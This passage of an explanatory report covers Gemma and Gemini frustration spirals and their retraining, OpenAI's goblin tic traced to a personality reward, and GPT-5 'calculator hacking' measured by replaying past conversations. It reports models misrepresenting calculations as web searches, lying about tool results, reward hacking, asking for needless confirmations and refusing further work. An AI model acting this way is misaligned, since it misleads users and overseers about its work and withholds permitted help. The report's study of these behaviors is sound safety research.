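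The study also offers evidence on the theory about despairing programmers. The researchers took the openings of 20 frustrated Gemma answers, reworded them to remove Gemma's style, and had several models continue them. Base models, which have learned from bulk text but had no post-training, were all somewhat prone to frustration. Post-training reduced the tendency in Qwen and OLMo but increased it in Gemma. When given a neutral opening to a puzzle answer, the post-trained Gemma model became highly frustrated in 6% of continuations, its base model in 2%, and the post-trained Qwen and OLMo models in none. The language may come from despair in the training text, but that can't explain why Google's models stood out. One reader of the researchers' post, also titled *Gemma Needs Help*, suspected that Google trains its models so hard to please that they break down when they can't. Soligo and colleagues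 could not test this without access to Google's post-training data.

### A remedy from 280 pairs of answers

The researchers first tried reassuring Gemma by telling it that it was "naturally calm and centered" and adding encouragement to each rejection. The average frustration score in three-turn puzzle conversations fell from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of responses still showed high frustration. A company that relied on a soothing system prompt would probably get a similar partial improvement.

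They then trained Gemma on the calmest of these answers, with the reassurance removed. Supervised fine-tuning on 650 of them did not help, and one version made Gemma slightly worse, apparently because its answers became longer. Direct preference optimization worked far better. It trains on pairs of answers to the same question, making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. With 280 pairs, each matching a calm answer with a frustrated one, the average share of responses showing high frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%. All the pairs came from number puzzles, yet the improvement carried over to ordinary questions and hostile users.

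The retrained model scored as well as the original on tests of mathematics, science, reasoning, truthfulness and emotional understanding, so it had not simply learned to give up on hard problems. The retraining was better at preventing spirals than at ending them. When the researchers started the retrained model partway through an extremely frustrated answer, 38% of its continuations were still highly frustrated. None of the tests reproduced a long session in a coding tool, where most of the complaints about Gemini arose, and nobody outside Google could retrain Gemini itself this way.

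### A text loop or a trait

Kilpatrick treated the episode as a malfunction with no deeper meaning and added that "Gemini is not having that bad of a day". On this view, the self-criticism is a by-product of text prediction, and only the loop needs fixing.

The researchers think the behavior deserves tracking whatever causes it. In their post, they call a model that abandons tasks or does something destructive mid-crisis "straightforwardly less reliable". They add, more tentatively, that if such states might involve genuine experience, the problem is worth acting on "even from a position of deep uncertainty". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the study that developers should test models for "something pertaining to psychological stability" as well as for capabilities (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 450*).

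The compiler log is evidence that this was more than a loop, because Gemini's comments grew darker over more than 20 attempts before it began repeating itself. A filter that stopped repeated sentences would have removed the last 86 and left the earlier comments. The concern about reliability also doesn't depend on whether Gemini has feelings. In one test, Gemini Flash announced that it would no longer respond to messages saying "Wrong" or "Incorrect", which is a refusal to work whatever the cause.

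The case for concern about welfare is much weaker. Soligo and colleagues say their results cannot distinguish internal states from role-play or from statistical patterns learned in training. A model's statements about itself are poor evidence either way. On 9 July 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, working as an agent in a public experiment called the AI Village, published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI". Carrigan's *Why we need a machine sociology #5* quotes Larissa Schiavo's warning that such self-reports "are not to be taken at face value". The same caution applies when Gemini denies having feelings. Android Authority's *Google says a fix for Gemini's shame spiral is on its way* (2025) reports that Gemini, when asked about the self-critical responses, said it was an AI "without feelings or a sense of self".

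The researchers do not recommend their remedy as a general policy. In a more capable model, training against distressed language might remove the words but not their cause, and developers would lose a warning sign. Measurements suggested that the retrained Gemma's internal signs of negative emotion had also weakened, but the researchers would still prefer post-training that never creates the problem.

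### What is still unknown about the fix

Google has not disclosed whether its updates changed the model's training, the system prompt, or the rules for stopping repeated text. It also did not publish how often the loops occurred before and after the updates, and does not appear to have announced a permanent fix. Its statements include no root-cause investigation like the one OpenAI later published about goblins in its models' metaphors.

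The evidence on later models is mixed. Soligo and colleagues note that Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes the model using a "table flipping emoticon" when frustrated. But when Dhoot and Shah repeated the rejection tests on Gemma 4 in *Failing to ragebait the new Gemma* (2026), they found it far less prone to frustration than Gemma 3, though slightly more so than other companies' models. When they replaced its first six answers with frustrated ones, its next replies became much calmer, whereas Gemma 3 carried on in the same tone. They found no clear reason for the change. Gemma 4's visible replies still became more frustrated as the rejections continued, while its written reasoning stayed analytical, although the margins of error on that comparison were wide.

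## Goblins in the metaphors of GPT-5 models, November 2025 to April 2026

OpenAI's GPT-5 models kept using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the Hacker News user pants2 gave examples from a single conversation, in which ChatGPT wrote that "this stuff turns into legal goblins fast" and introduced a key point as "the important goblin". The habit was milder than the Gemini models' self-insults, which Google did not publicly explain. On 29 April 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it found the cause of its models' habit.

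### A word count that began with a hunch

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked the model's answers for specific verbal tics. It included "goblin" and "gremlin" in the check on a safety researcher's hunch. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

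This kind of telemetry compares how often a word occurs in a fixed number of answers before and after a release. A rise of 175% means the word appears 2.75 times as often, but it can still be rare. If "goblin" had appeared in 4 of every 100,000 answers, it would now appear in 11, and most users would go months without seeing it. OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming, and its account mentions no further action until GPT-5.4, about four months later. That was a reasonable decision about a harmless word, but it left the cause in place while the company trained more models.

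Someone also has to read samples of the counted text, because people use ChatGPT to write fantasy stories, where goblins belong. When OpenAI later searched its training data for other creatures, it classed raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The larger weakness is that a count covers only the words on the list. A company could instead rank every word by how much more often the new model uses it than the old one did, which might have turned up "goblin" without anyone suspecting it first. Such a ranking would also produce many false alarms, since news events and new products change people's vocabulary too. It would probably have missed the same models' habit of using a web browser as a calculator, which doesn't necessarily put unusual words in the answer.

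OpenAI acknowledged that the habit may be older than GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist's *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a blogger's search of their own chat history, which found "gremlin" on 23 November 2024, in a conversation with GPT-4o, and "goblin" on 27 March 2025. Gremlins were frequent in March and April 2025. One person's chats can't show how common the words were among all users, particularly as this user often wrote to ChatGPT casually and thought that a casual tone made the words more likely.

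The blogger Ace Linguist guessed that the words came from Tumblr and Reddit, where people jokingly call themselves goblins and gremlins. In 2024, OpenAI made a deal to use Reddit's content, and it reportedly made one with Tumblr's owner too. The guess is compatible with what OpenAI found. Reinforcement learning works on answers that the model already produces at least occasionally, so the model must have first learned to use the words some other way.

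### Two thirds of the goblins came from one personality

GPT-5.4 brought a much bigger increase. OpenAI published the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) on 5 March, and employees and users soon noticed the references to creatures. The user pants2 estimated that "goblin" or "gremlin" turned up in more than half of their conversations, and another person in the thread was getting one every hour. One reader suggested that the words were an efficient way to describe hidden complexity, as when engineers talk about gremlins in a machine, and another wondered whether OpenAI had planted them as a watermark.

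OpenAI analyzed its traffic again, this time comparing groups of users. ChatGPT users could choose among several preset styles, called personalities. The "Nerdy" personality added a system prompt telling the model to be "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and to counter pretension with playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin".

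Nerdy's share of the goblins was therefore about 27 times its share of the responses (66.7 divided by 2.5). The contrast with everyone else's responses was sharper still. Take 100,000 responses containing 300 goblins between them, a number chosen to make the division easy:

| | Responses | Goblins | Goblins per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerdy | 2,500 | 200 | 80 |
| All others | 97,500 | 100 | about 1.03 |

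The rate under Nerdy was about 78 times the rate elsewhere. This is higher than the ratio of 27 to the overall average because that average includes the goblins in Nerdy responses.

OpenAI reasoned that if the models had only picked up an internet fashion, the word would have spread more evenly. The prompt was part of the explanation, since a model told to be playful will use more odd metaphors. But the prompt did not mention goblins, and goblins had become more common from one model to the next. OpenAI began to suspect that the cause was the training that teaches its models to adopt a personality.

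### Auditing the reward

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to audit answers that its models had written during reinforcement learning. Codex compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

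The audit is informative because it compares answers to the same task. Suppose the scorer gives higher scores to answers about black holes than to answers about tax forms, and the model also mentions goblins more often when it writes about black holes. If all the answers were pooled, goblins would appear to raise scores even if they had no effect. Comparing only answers to the same black-hole question rules out that explanation.

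The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it does not measure the size of the advantage. It also does not show that the word itself raised the scores. Answers with goblins may have been wittier throughout and scored higher for that reason. OpenAI could have checked by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same answers and rescoring them, but its account describes no such test.

The scorer may have rewarded goblin metaphors directly, or it may have rewarded wit that the model had learned to express through goblins. Either would affect the model's habits in much the same way, because rewarding a witty response also reinforces the words that appear in it. The difference matters more when repairing the reward. Engineers can correct a scorer that favors goblins, but if the scorer rewards wit and the model has learned one particular way to be witty, a replacement scorer could easily produce another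 tic.

This fault was smaller than the one in GPT-4o, where several reward signals together had shifted the model toward flattery. A single reward signal with a narrow purpose seems to have been enough to cause this one, and it was active only during training on the Nerdy personality.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

The reward audit explained why Nerdy users saw so many goblins, but a third of all mentions came from responses without that personality. OpenAI tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. As mentions rose with the prompt, they rose by nearly the same proportion without it.

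Equal relative growth can look very unequal to users. If Nerdy went from 80 goblins per 1,000 responses to 160 while the rest of ChatGPT went from 1 to 2, both rates would have doubled, but Nerdy's would still be 80 times as high. The habit can therefore have spread and still be heavily concentrated in one personality.

There are two ways it could have spread. The same model produces every personality, so training that changes its behavior in one can change the others directly. The habit can also travel through training data, because companies often use a model's own answers as examples in supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI described the second route as a loop:

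1. A reward favors a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring answers contain a distinctive tic.
3. The model uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. The company uses some of those answers for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model becomes still more comfortable with the tic.

If each pass through the loop doubled the frequency of the tic, five passes would make it 32 times as frequent. Examples can also be stored without the prompt that produced them. An answer with a goblin metaphor written under the Nerdy prompt would then teach the next model to mention goblins in ordinary conversation.

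OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. That makes the loop plausible, but doesn't show how much of the increase it caused. The parallel rise during training could also have another cause, since a second reward or dataset that favored creatures everywhere would produce similar curves. Training two copies of a model, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and comparing how often each mentions goblins would settle whether the reward caused the rise. OpenAI reported no such experiment and said only that its evidence "suggests" transfer.

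*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested part of the explanation on two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers generated thousands of answers that all mentioned a goblin and fine-tuned both models on them. They repeated the training under different system prompts, including the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, and measured how often goblins then appeared under the training prompt and under others.

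The habit was mostly limited to the prompt used in training. After training with the Nerdy sentence, mentions of goblins were 61.9 percentage points more common under that prompt than under the others. The result changed when the researchers first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt and then trained it again under a persona. The following figures are averages over three persona prompts.

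| Goblin training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt, then under the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Most of the 68.0% in the last row was already present after the first stage. The persona training then added about 22 points under prompts it had not used, although on its own it had produced almost no goblins under those prompts.

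To explain this, Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when no character is specified, and that this default influences all its other personas. The effects of training would then spread widely if it changes the default, but stay local if it changes only a more distant persona. In 120 fine-tuned models covering goblins and three other behaviors, habits tended to stay more local the further the training prompt was from the default in the model's internal representations, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

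Given these results, OpenAI's account also requires that the ordinary ChatGPT persona already had some tendency to mention goblins. Otherwise, a reward applied only under Nerdy would not necessarily have put them in everyone else's answers. Two plausible sources of that tendency are the older habit that Ace Linguist noticed in GPT-4o and the recycled answers in the fine-tuning data.

The experiment only loosely copies what OpenAI did. Every training answer contained a goblin, the models were small, and the researchers taught the habit by imitation instead of reward. When the same team used reinforcement learning on a coding task, a model that learned to cheat under an "expert Python programmer" prompt cheated in 49.8% of answers under that prompt and in 53.6% under one that explicitly told it not to. Rewarded habits may therefore spread more easily than imitated ones, although cheating on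 a programming test is very different from choosing a metaphor.

### Repairs that came too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, soon after GPT-5.4 came out. Mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking then dropped, as expected from the traffic figures. In the example of 300 goblins, moving all the Nerdy users to other personalities would leave about 103. Retiring Nerdy was a small change and an effective mitigation, but it took the personality away from everyone who liked it, including users who didn't mind the goblins.

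The company also removed the reward signal that favored creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. Both changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. That model launched in late April without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even when the comparison excluded Nerdy responses. By then the habit did not depend on the Nerdy prompt.

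Such delays are likely whenever a company develops several models at once. Suppose it needs four months to train and test a model and starts a new one every two months, so that two are always in progress. If engineers correct a reward signal today, both models will still be released with the old habit unless someone interrupts their training, and the first corrected model will reach users in four to six months. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were released only about seven weeks apart, which left little time for a discovery about one to influence the other.

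If OpenAI had traced the goblins to the Nerdy reward when it first counted them in November, it might have corrected the reward before GPT-5.5 began training. It had little reason to hurry over a harmless word, but it did not yet know that the cause was a reward it would keep using.

OpenAI employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* recounts that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. OpenAI responded by adding a line to Codex's instructions telling the model never to talk about "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant to the user's request.

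As with any prompt, the model could fail to follow this instruction, which covered only Codex. According to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*, one user complained that the creatures kept appearing in Codex after the update that was meant to stop them. Barron Roth, a Google employee, ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, a separate program for AI agents, and posted logs in which an agent used "goblin" several times in one day. According to Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'*, the model seemed to be using the word in place of "thingy".

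A developer who wants to keep a playful personality could instead try to keep its habits from spreading. Zhao and colleagues added a training penalty for drifting from the original model's answers when there was no system prompt. They tested it on a goblin habit taught under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", which normally spreads widely. In Qwen, the penalty cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, from 56.0% to 61.0%. The penalty would have spared most ChatGPT users the goblins, but not those using the Nerdy personality.

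### Journalists found the instruction first

OpenAI had itself published the instruction, without drawing attention to it. The company publishes the code of Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a text terminal, and the latest release included the instructions for GPT-5.5. These were more than 3,500 words long and included the ban on mentioning creatures twice, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*.

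On Tuesday, 28 April, Willison (2026) quoted the ban on his blog and Wired published a report about it. Without an explanation, people guessed at its purpose. Gizmodo considered whether the creatures were canary words, planted to reveal when an attacker had tampered with the model's instructions, but thought random words would work better. Others suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI did not answer Gizmodo's request for comment that night, but Nick Pash, who works on Codex, told Roth that the behavior in his logs was "indeed one of the reasons" for the ban and denied that it was a marketing gimmick.

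OpenAI published its full explanation on Wednesday. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* inferred that public interest had pushed the company to do so. The timing supports this, since OpenAI had retired the Nerdy personality about six weeks earlier. Users had been complaining since the GPT-5.4 launch, but they got an answer only after the press had started joking about the subject.

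One outsider investigated and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. The LessWrong post *goblin mode 24 hours later* reports about an hour of tests on five GPT-5 models, with ten answers per model to each question. Asked what they would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, the models mentioned goblins in only 2 of 50 answers. Asked for a favorite word beginning with "g" and ending with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times out of ten, but GPT-5.5 never did. The author took this as evidence against a training cause and leaned toward the idea that coding personas sometimes led the models to mention goblins.

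Ten short answers are too few to detect an uncommon habit. If a model mentions goblins in 1% of its answers, a sample of ten will contain none about 90% of the time. The questions also did not test the behavior users were complaining about. A model that shows no preference for the word "goblin" can still use it as a metaphor for a messy contract. One reader of the post had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor and told it that he liked the goblins, and they then appeared in every other turn. OpenAI's traffic counts included long, informal conversations like this one, which the short tests left out.

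Another reader noted that "gremlin" is an old engineering term for a mysterious fault, and suspected that a tester who did not know it had mistaken an ordinary figure of speech for a strange fixation. This might explain a few reports, but not the sudden increases across model releases or the concentration in one personality.

### A joke with a serious cause

OpenAI's published counts end with GPT-5.5, so they do not show whether models trained without the Nerdy reward lost the habit. Later complaints have been about other words. In August 2026, users noticed ChatGPT swearing in ordinary conversations. Hi-News.ru's *ChatGPT внезапно начал материться. Что с ним произошло?* (2026) noted that the swearing coincided with free users' move to GPT-5.6 Luna, but OpenAI had not confirmed a connection. In November, TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing*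 (2026) covered a report from the testing company Vals. The report's author, Connor Frank, found that models swear "when stuck, and mostly to themselves". None of this suggests that the Nerdy reward caused the swearing. Swearing during failed tasks looks more like Gemini's self-criticism than a decorative metaphor.

Much of the press treated the goblins as comedy. Mother Jones illustrated *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) with a picture of Altman in a tuxedo, covered in small green creatures. OpenAI acknowledged that some people found the habit delightful, and published a command that let Codex users remove the ban. The Decoder agreed that the habit was funny but saw a "deeper problem in AI training". Zhao and colleagues studied goblins alongside sycophancy and cheating on programming tests to examine how far a learned behavior spreads.

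The mechanism deserves to be taken seriously. The evidence that a reward favored creature words is strong, and the evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy personality to the rest of ChatGPT is good but incomplete. The same process could spread a more harmful habit. If a personality reward favored answers that sounded slightly too certain, the model might carry that certainty into medical or legal questions, where it could do real damage. That habit would also be harder to detect, because there would be no odd word for users to notice or engineers to count.

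The delay itself is weaker evidence of danger. OpenAI retired the personality about four months after its first count, but it had judged the habit harmless and might have moved much faster on a serious one. OpenAI also says the inquiry gave its researchers new tools for auditing model behavior. The same-task comparison it used on the reward could work for overconfidence too, if someone suspected the problem and had a reliable way to label overconfident answers.

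## A browser used as a calculator, and a test that replays old conversations

GPT-5.1, the model in which OpenAI first counted mentions of goblins, was also the first to sometimes use its web browser as a calculator and present the calculation as a search. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and users were unlikely to notice it.

Suppose a user asks what a salary of $41,300 will be after a 3.5% raise. The model enters 41,300 × 1.035 in the browser tool, gets $42,745.50 and tells the user that it looked the figure up. The figure is correct, and using the browser adds a few seconds at most. But the user now wrongly believes that a web page supports the number.

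OpenAI's GPT-5.4 system card lists using the browser as a calculator among deceptive behaviors, although the habit does little direct harm. Someone who takes a search as a sign that the model checked its facts may trust the answer too much.

The cause is still unclear. OpenAI classes calculator hacking as reward hacking, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues), the fullest technical account, does not identify the reward. The GPT-5.4 card lists the habit as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". That name suggests a connection with citing sources, but the card does not explain the connection.

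OpenAI's researchers had reported the habit publicly by December 2025, within weeks of GPT-5.1's launch. Williams and colleagues mention no user complaints, which is unsurprising because a user would see an ordinary search and a correct sum. The researchers' automated graders could read the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI does not show to the public.

According to OpenAI, calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behavior in its charts of the GPT-5 models. That rate was presumably above 322 per 100,000 replies, the rate at which GPT-5.4 stated invented facts. In GPT-5.2, released in December, the rate of calculator hacking was 11 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues do not explain the fall. OpenAI may have corrected the reward, or another change in training may have suppressed the behavior.

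### A known habit triples

In March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking, the next model in the series to reason at length before answering. Williams and colleagues forecast how often it would misbehave in 20 ways and then measured the real rates. Four of the 20 are nuisances that involve tools or the model's account of its own work. The figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
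|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Asking for needless confirmation instead of finishing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Lying about tools, such as inventing their results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |

Needless confirmations fell by more than half, and false claims of background work fell by almost half. Calculator hacking more than tripled, although OpenAI had known about it for months and had a grader that could count it. Lying about tools also tripled, but the forecast for that increase was almost exactly right.

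OpenAI gave a more reassuring assessment at launch, saying in the GPT-5.4 card that the release was "unlikely to produce very significant increases in disallowed or misaligned behavior". That statement relied on an earlier set of forecasts than the ones in the table, and OpenAI added that it was most confident about the most concerning categories, which presumably did not include calculator hacking.

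Even after the increase, the habit affected only 35.2 of every 100,000 replies, or about one in 2,800. Someone who received 50 replies a day would encounter it about once every eight weeks, and a lie about tools roughly every ten days. Few people would recognize a pattern at those rates, so a company that waited for complaints might never hear of it.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the GPT-5.2 figures come from December and January and the GPT-5.4 figures from two weeks in March. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more over one model's lifetime than from one model to the next, partly because people's requests change and OpenAI adjusts its system prompts. A threefold rise is harder to explain by this kind of variation.

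### How to replay a conversation

The forecasts came from deployment simulation, a method in which a company replays past conversations with a model it has not yet released. Williams and colleagues describe it in stages:

1. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest. What remains is called a prefix.
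2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has described before.
4. The researchers add any important discoveries to their list, write grading instructions for each behavior and freeze them, which prevents anyone from adjusting a definition later to suit the results.
5. An AI grader applies the instructions to the new replies. The share that it flags is the forecast, which the company can consider when it decides whether to release the model.
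6. After the release, the researchers apply the same instructions to the model's real replies and compare the rates.

In the salary example, the prefix would end with the user's question about the raise. The test would remove GPT-5.2's answer and have GPT-5.4 write a new one. The grader would then check whether GPT-5.4 had used the browser as a calculator while pretending to search. If the grader flagged 35 of 100,000 new replies, the forecast would be 35 per 100,000.

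Replaying old conversations has two advantages over the A/B test that OpenAI ran on its flattering GPT-4o update. It doesn't expose users to the new model during the test, and researchers count faults instead of measuring approval. Models also seem to treat the replays much like real use. GPT-5.2 classed 5.1% of replays and 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of cases in conventional evaluations.

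The model writes only one reply per conversation, so the replay can't show how the user would respond or how often a quirk would recur in the same conversation. The earlier replies in each prefix also come from the older model. A habit that builds on the model's own words, as Gemini's self-criticism did, could therefore look rarer than it is. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found that it didn't meaningfully improve their forecasts, but their graders judged only the last reply.

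The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 contributed about 200,000 each. OpenAI used conversations only from people who allow it to improve its models with their data, and automatically removed identifying details. The researchers also excluded:

- Temporary Chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations that users do not want to keep
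- conversations by OpenAI employees
- ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organizations
- the API and Codex
- any conversation with an attached file

These exclusions matter more for tool habits than for most other behaviors. People who upload spreadsheets or use the model at work probably ask for more calculations than the average ChatGPT user, so the rate of calculator hacking across all of OpenAI's products could be quite different from the study's rate.

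### How rare a new habit can be

Finding an unknown misbehavior is harder than counting a known one, which requires only a grader. Williams and colleagues worked out in advance how common a new misbehavior would have to be for them to expect to find it in the roughly 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4. They required a new type to appear at least ten times in the sample and assumed that the audit would recognize every type that did.

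Ten cases in 700,000 is a rate of about 1.4 per 100,000. But a behavior with that rate would often appear fewer than ten times by chance, so the threshold has to be higher. The binomial distribution gives these chances. It describes how often an event occurs in a fixed number of independent trials.

| True rate per 100,000 | Expected cases in 700,000 | Chance of fewer than ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 10 | 46% |
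| 2.1 | 15 | 7% |
| 2.9 | 20 | 0.5% |

The researchers allowed for up to ten new types and accepted a 5% chance of missing any of them, or 0.5% for each type, as in the last row of the table. If an audit finds nothing, they can therefore rule out only new types that occur at least 2.9 times per 100,000 replies, a rate at which they would expect about 20 cases in the sample. A type just below that rate would occur nearly 2,900 times in 100 million replies.

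The audit found no new type of misbehavior in GPT-5.4. The strength of this evidence depends on the assumption that the audit recognizes anything that appears ten times. That assumption could be wrong, because the AI auditor has no description of what to look for and could read a strange habit ten times and consider it normal each time.

The only direct evidence on this question comes from calculator hacking. The researchers simulated the release of GPT-5.1 using older conversations and concluded that the audit would have found the behavior before users encountered it. But they already knew about the behavior when they ran the simulation, and it was unusually common. If GPT-5.1 did it in more than 322 of every 100,000 replies, an accurate replay of 200,000 conversations would contain over 600 cases. Williams and colleagues call the result "limited positive evidence" about the audit's sensitivity,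 which seems right.

The threshold may also be higher before a release. The study took the prefixes for its GPT-5.4 forecast from a sample of only about 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations. By the same standard, an audit of that many replays could rule out only new types with rates above about 10 per 100,000. Calculator hacking, at its GPT-5.2 rate, would barely have exceeded that threshold.

The search also covered only misaligned behavior, so a new verbal tic would not have counted, however often it appeared. OpenAI notes that the method could measure any property of a model's answers, so a company could search the same replays for overused words or needless follow-up questions with little extra work.

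### What the forecasts got right

The simulation correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would become more or less common 92% of the time, compared with 54% for an existing test. These figures, the study's most prominent result, cover only disallowed content, such as hate speech and sexual material. The existing test consists of difficult prompts that had caused earlier models to produce such content, and it has no equivalent for calculator hacking or lying about tools. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail before launch* gives the figures directly after mentioning the 20 categories, which makes them seem to cover all 20.

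The comparison also includes only the 13 cases, across three releases, in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got 12 right and the existing test got 7. Three of the test's six errors concerned extremist content, where none of the models had failed any prompt, so the test could not indicate a change in either direction. When smaller changes are included, the simulation got 20 of 27 right and the test got 16, a much narrower lead.

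Across all categories, including the tool habits, the simulation predicted the direction of 84% of the larger changes. This is a good result, but there is no comparable figure for the existing test.

The forecast rates were usually close to the real ones. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if a behavior really occurred 10 times per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Forecast and real rates also had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some misbehaviors are hundreds of times more common than others, and anyone who knew the previous model's rates could put them in roughly the right order.

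Williams and colleagues therefore set a harder test, which was whether their GPT-5.4 forecasts could beat the simple assumption that every rate would stay the same as in GPT-5.2. They scored both by how improbable the real results would have been if the forecast were true. If *p* is the forecast rate and *K* of *N* replies show the behavior, the penalty per reply is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*.

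The penalty is smallest when *p* equals the real rate, *K*/*N*. It rises steeply when a forecaster says something will almost never happen and that thing then happens often.

The simulation had a lower penalty than the no-change assumption in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two-thirds of the time. The study therefore provides no evidence that the simulation was better overall.

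A few common behaviors largely determined this outcome. The simulation gained a lot by predicting the rise in lying about tools, but it lost almost exactly as much on invented facts, which rose from 268 to 322 per 100,000 instead of falling to 127 as predicted. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

The researchers point out that many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favors a prediction of no change. The simulation came closer than that prediction in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is a reasonable defense of the method, because large changes matter most to a company deciding whether to release a model.

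The company doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it has to decide whether to believe a forecast of a large change. For the tool habits, the simulation forecast three large changes: needless confirmations would halve, lies about tools would triple, and calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of its previous rate. The first two happened, but calculator hacking rose.

Williams and colleagues registered a first set of forecasts in early March, around the time GPT-5.4 launched. They then made the replays more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, more than six weeks after the launch. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the second set was still a blind test.

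After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes. One was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse than it was. Before the corrections, the simulation led in 12 of 20 categories with a p-value of 0.20, so the conclusion would have been the same.

### Why the calculator forecast was 21 times too low

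The forecast for calculator hacking was the worst of the 20, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 when the real rate was 35.2. An underestimate is more dangerous than an overestimate, because a company that trusted this forecast would have believed that the behavior was disappearing.

A replay can go wrong in two ways. People may talk to the new model about different things, or the replay may differ from the real product, for example in the tools and settings available to the model. To isolate the second problem, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same as in real use, any difference from the real rate, apart from chance, had to come from the replay environment.

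The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been about a factor of 2.5. Since the two sources of error multiply, the environment must have made the forecast for calculator hacking at least eight times too low (21 divided by 2.5).

Williams and colleagues suspect the main problem was technical. They generated the replays with a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT users, and they say they have since fixed this. This difference could have hidden calculator hacking, which requires the model to have a browser and use it as it would in ChatGPT. But lying about tools also depends on the tools, and the forecast for it was off by only 4%. So a replay environment that differs from the real one can badly distort one tool-related behavior and barely affect another, which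 makes it hard to know which forecasts to trust.

A deeper problem is that tools depend on things outside the conversation. A web page may have changed since the original chat, and a file may no longer exist. Letting an unreleased model use real tools would also be risky, since it could leak private information or damage files during a test meant to predict such accidents.

The researchers' solution is a second language model that imitates the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. When the model under test issues a command, the second model writes a plausible response. The researchers gave the second model the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

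They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the simulation ran without the extra help, and 49.5% of the time with all of the extra help, which is about the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions this way, its rates of misbehavior were also close to those in the real sessions.

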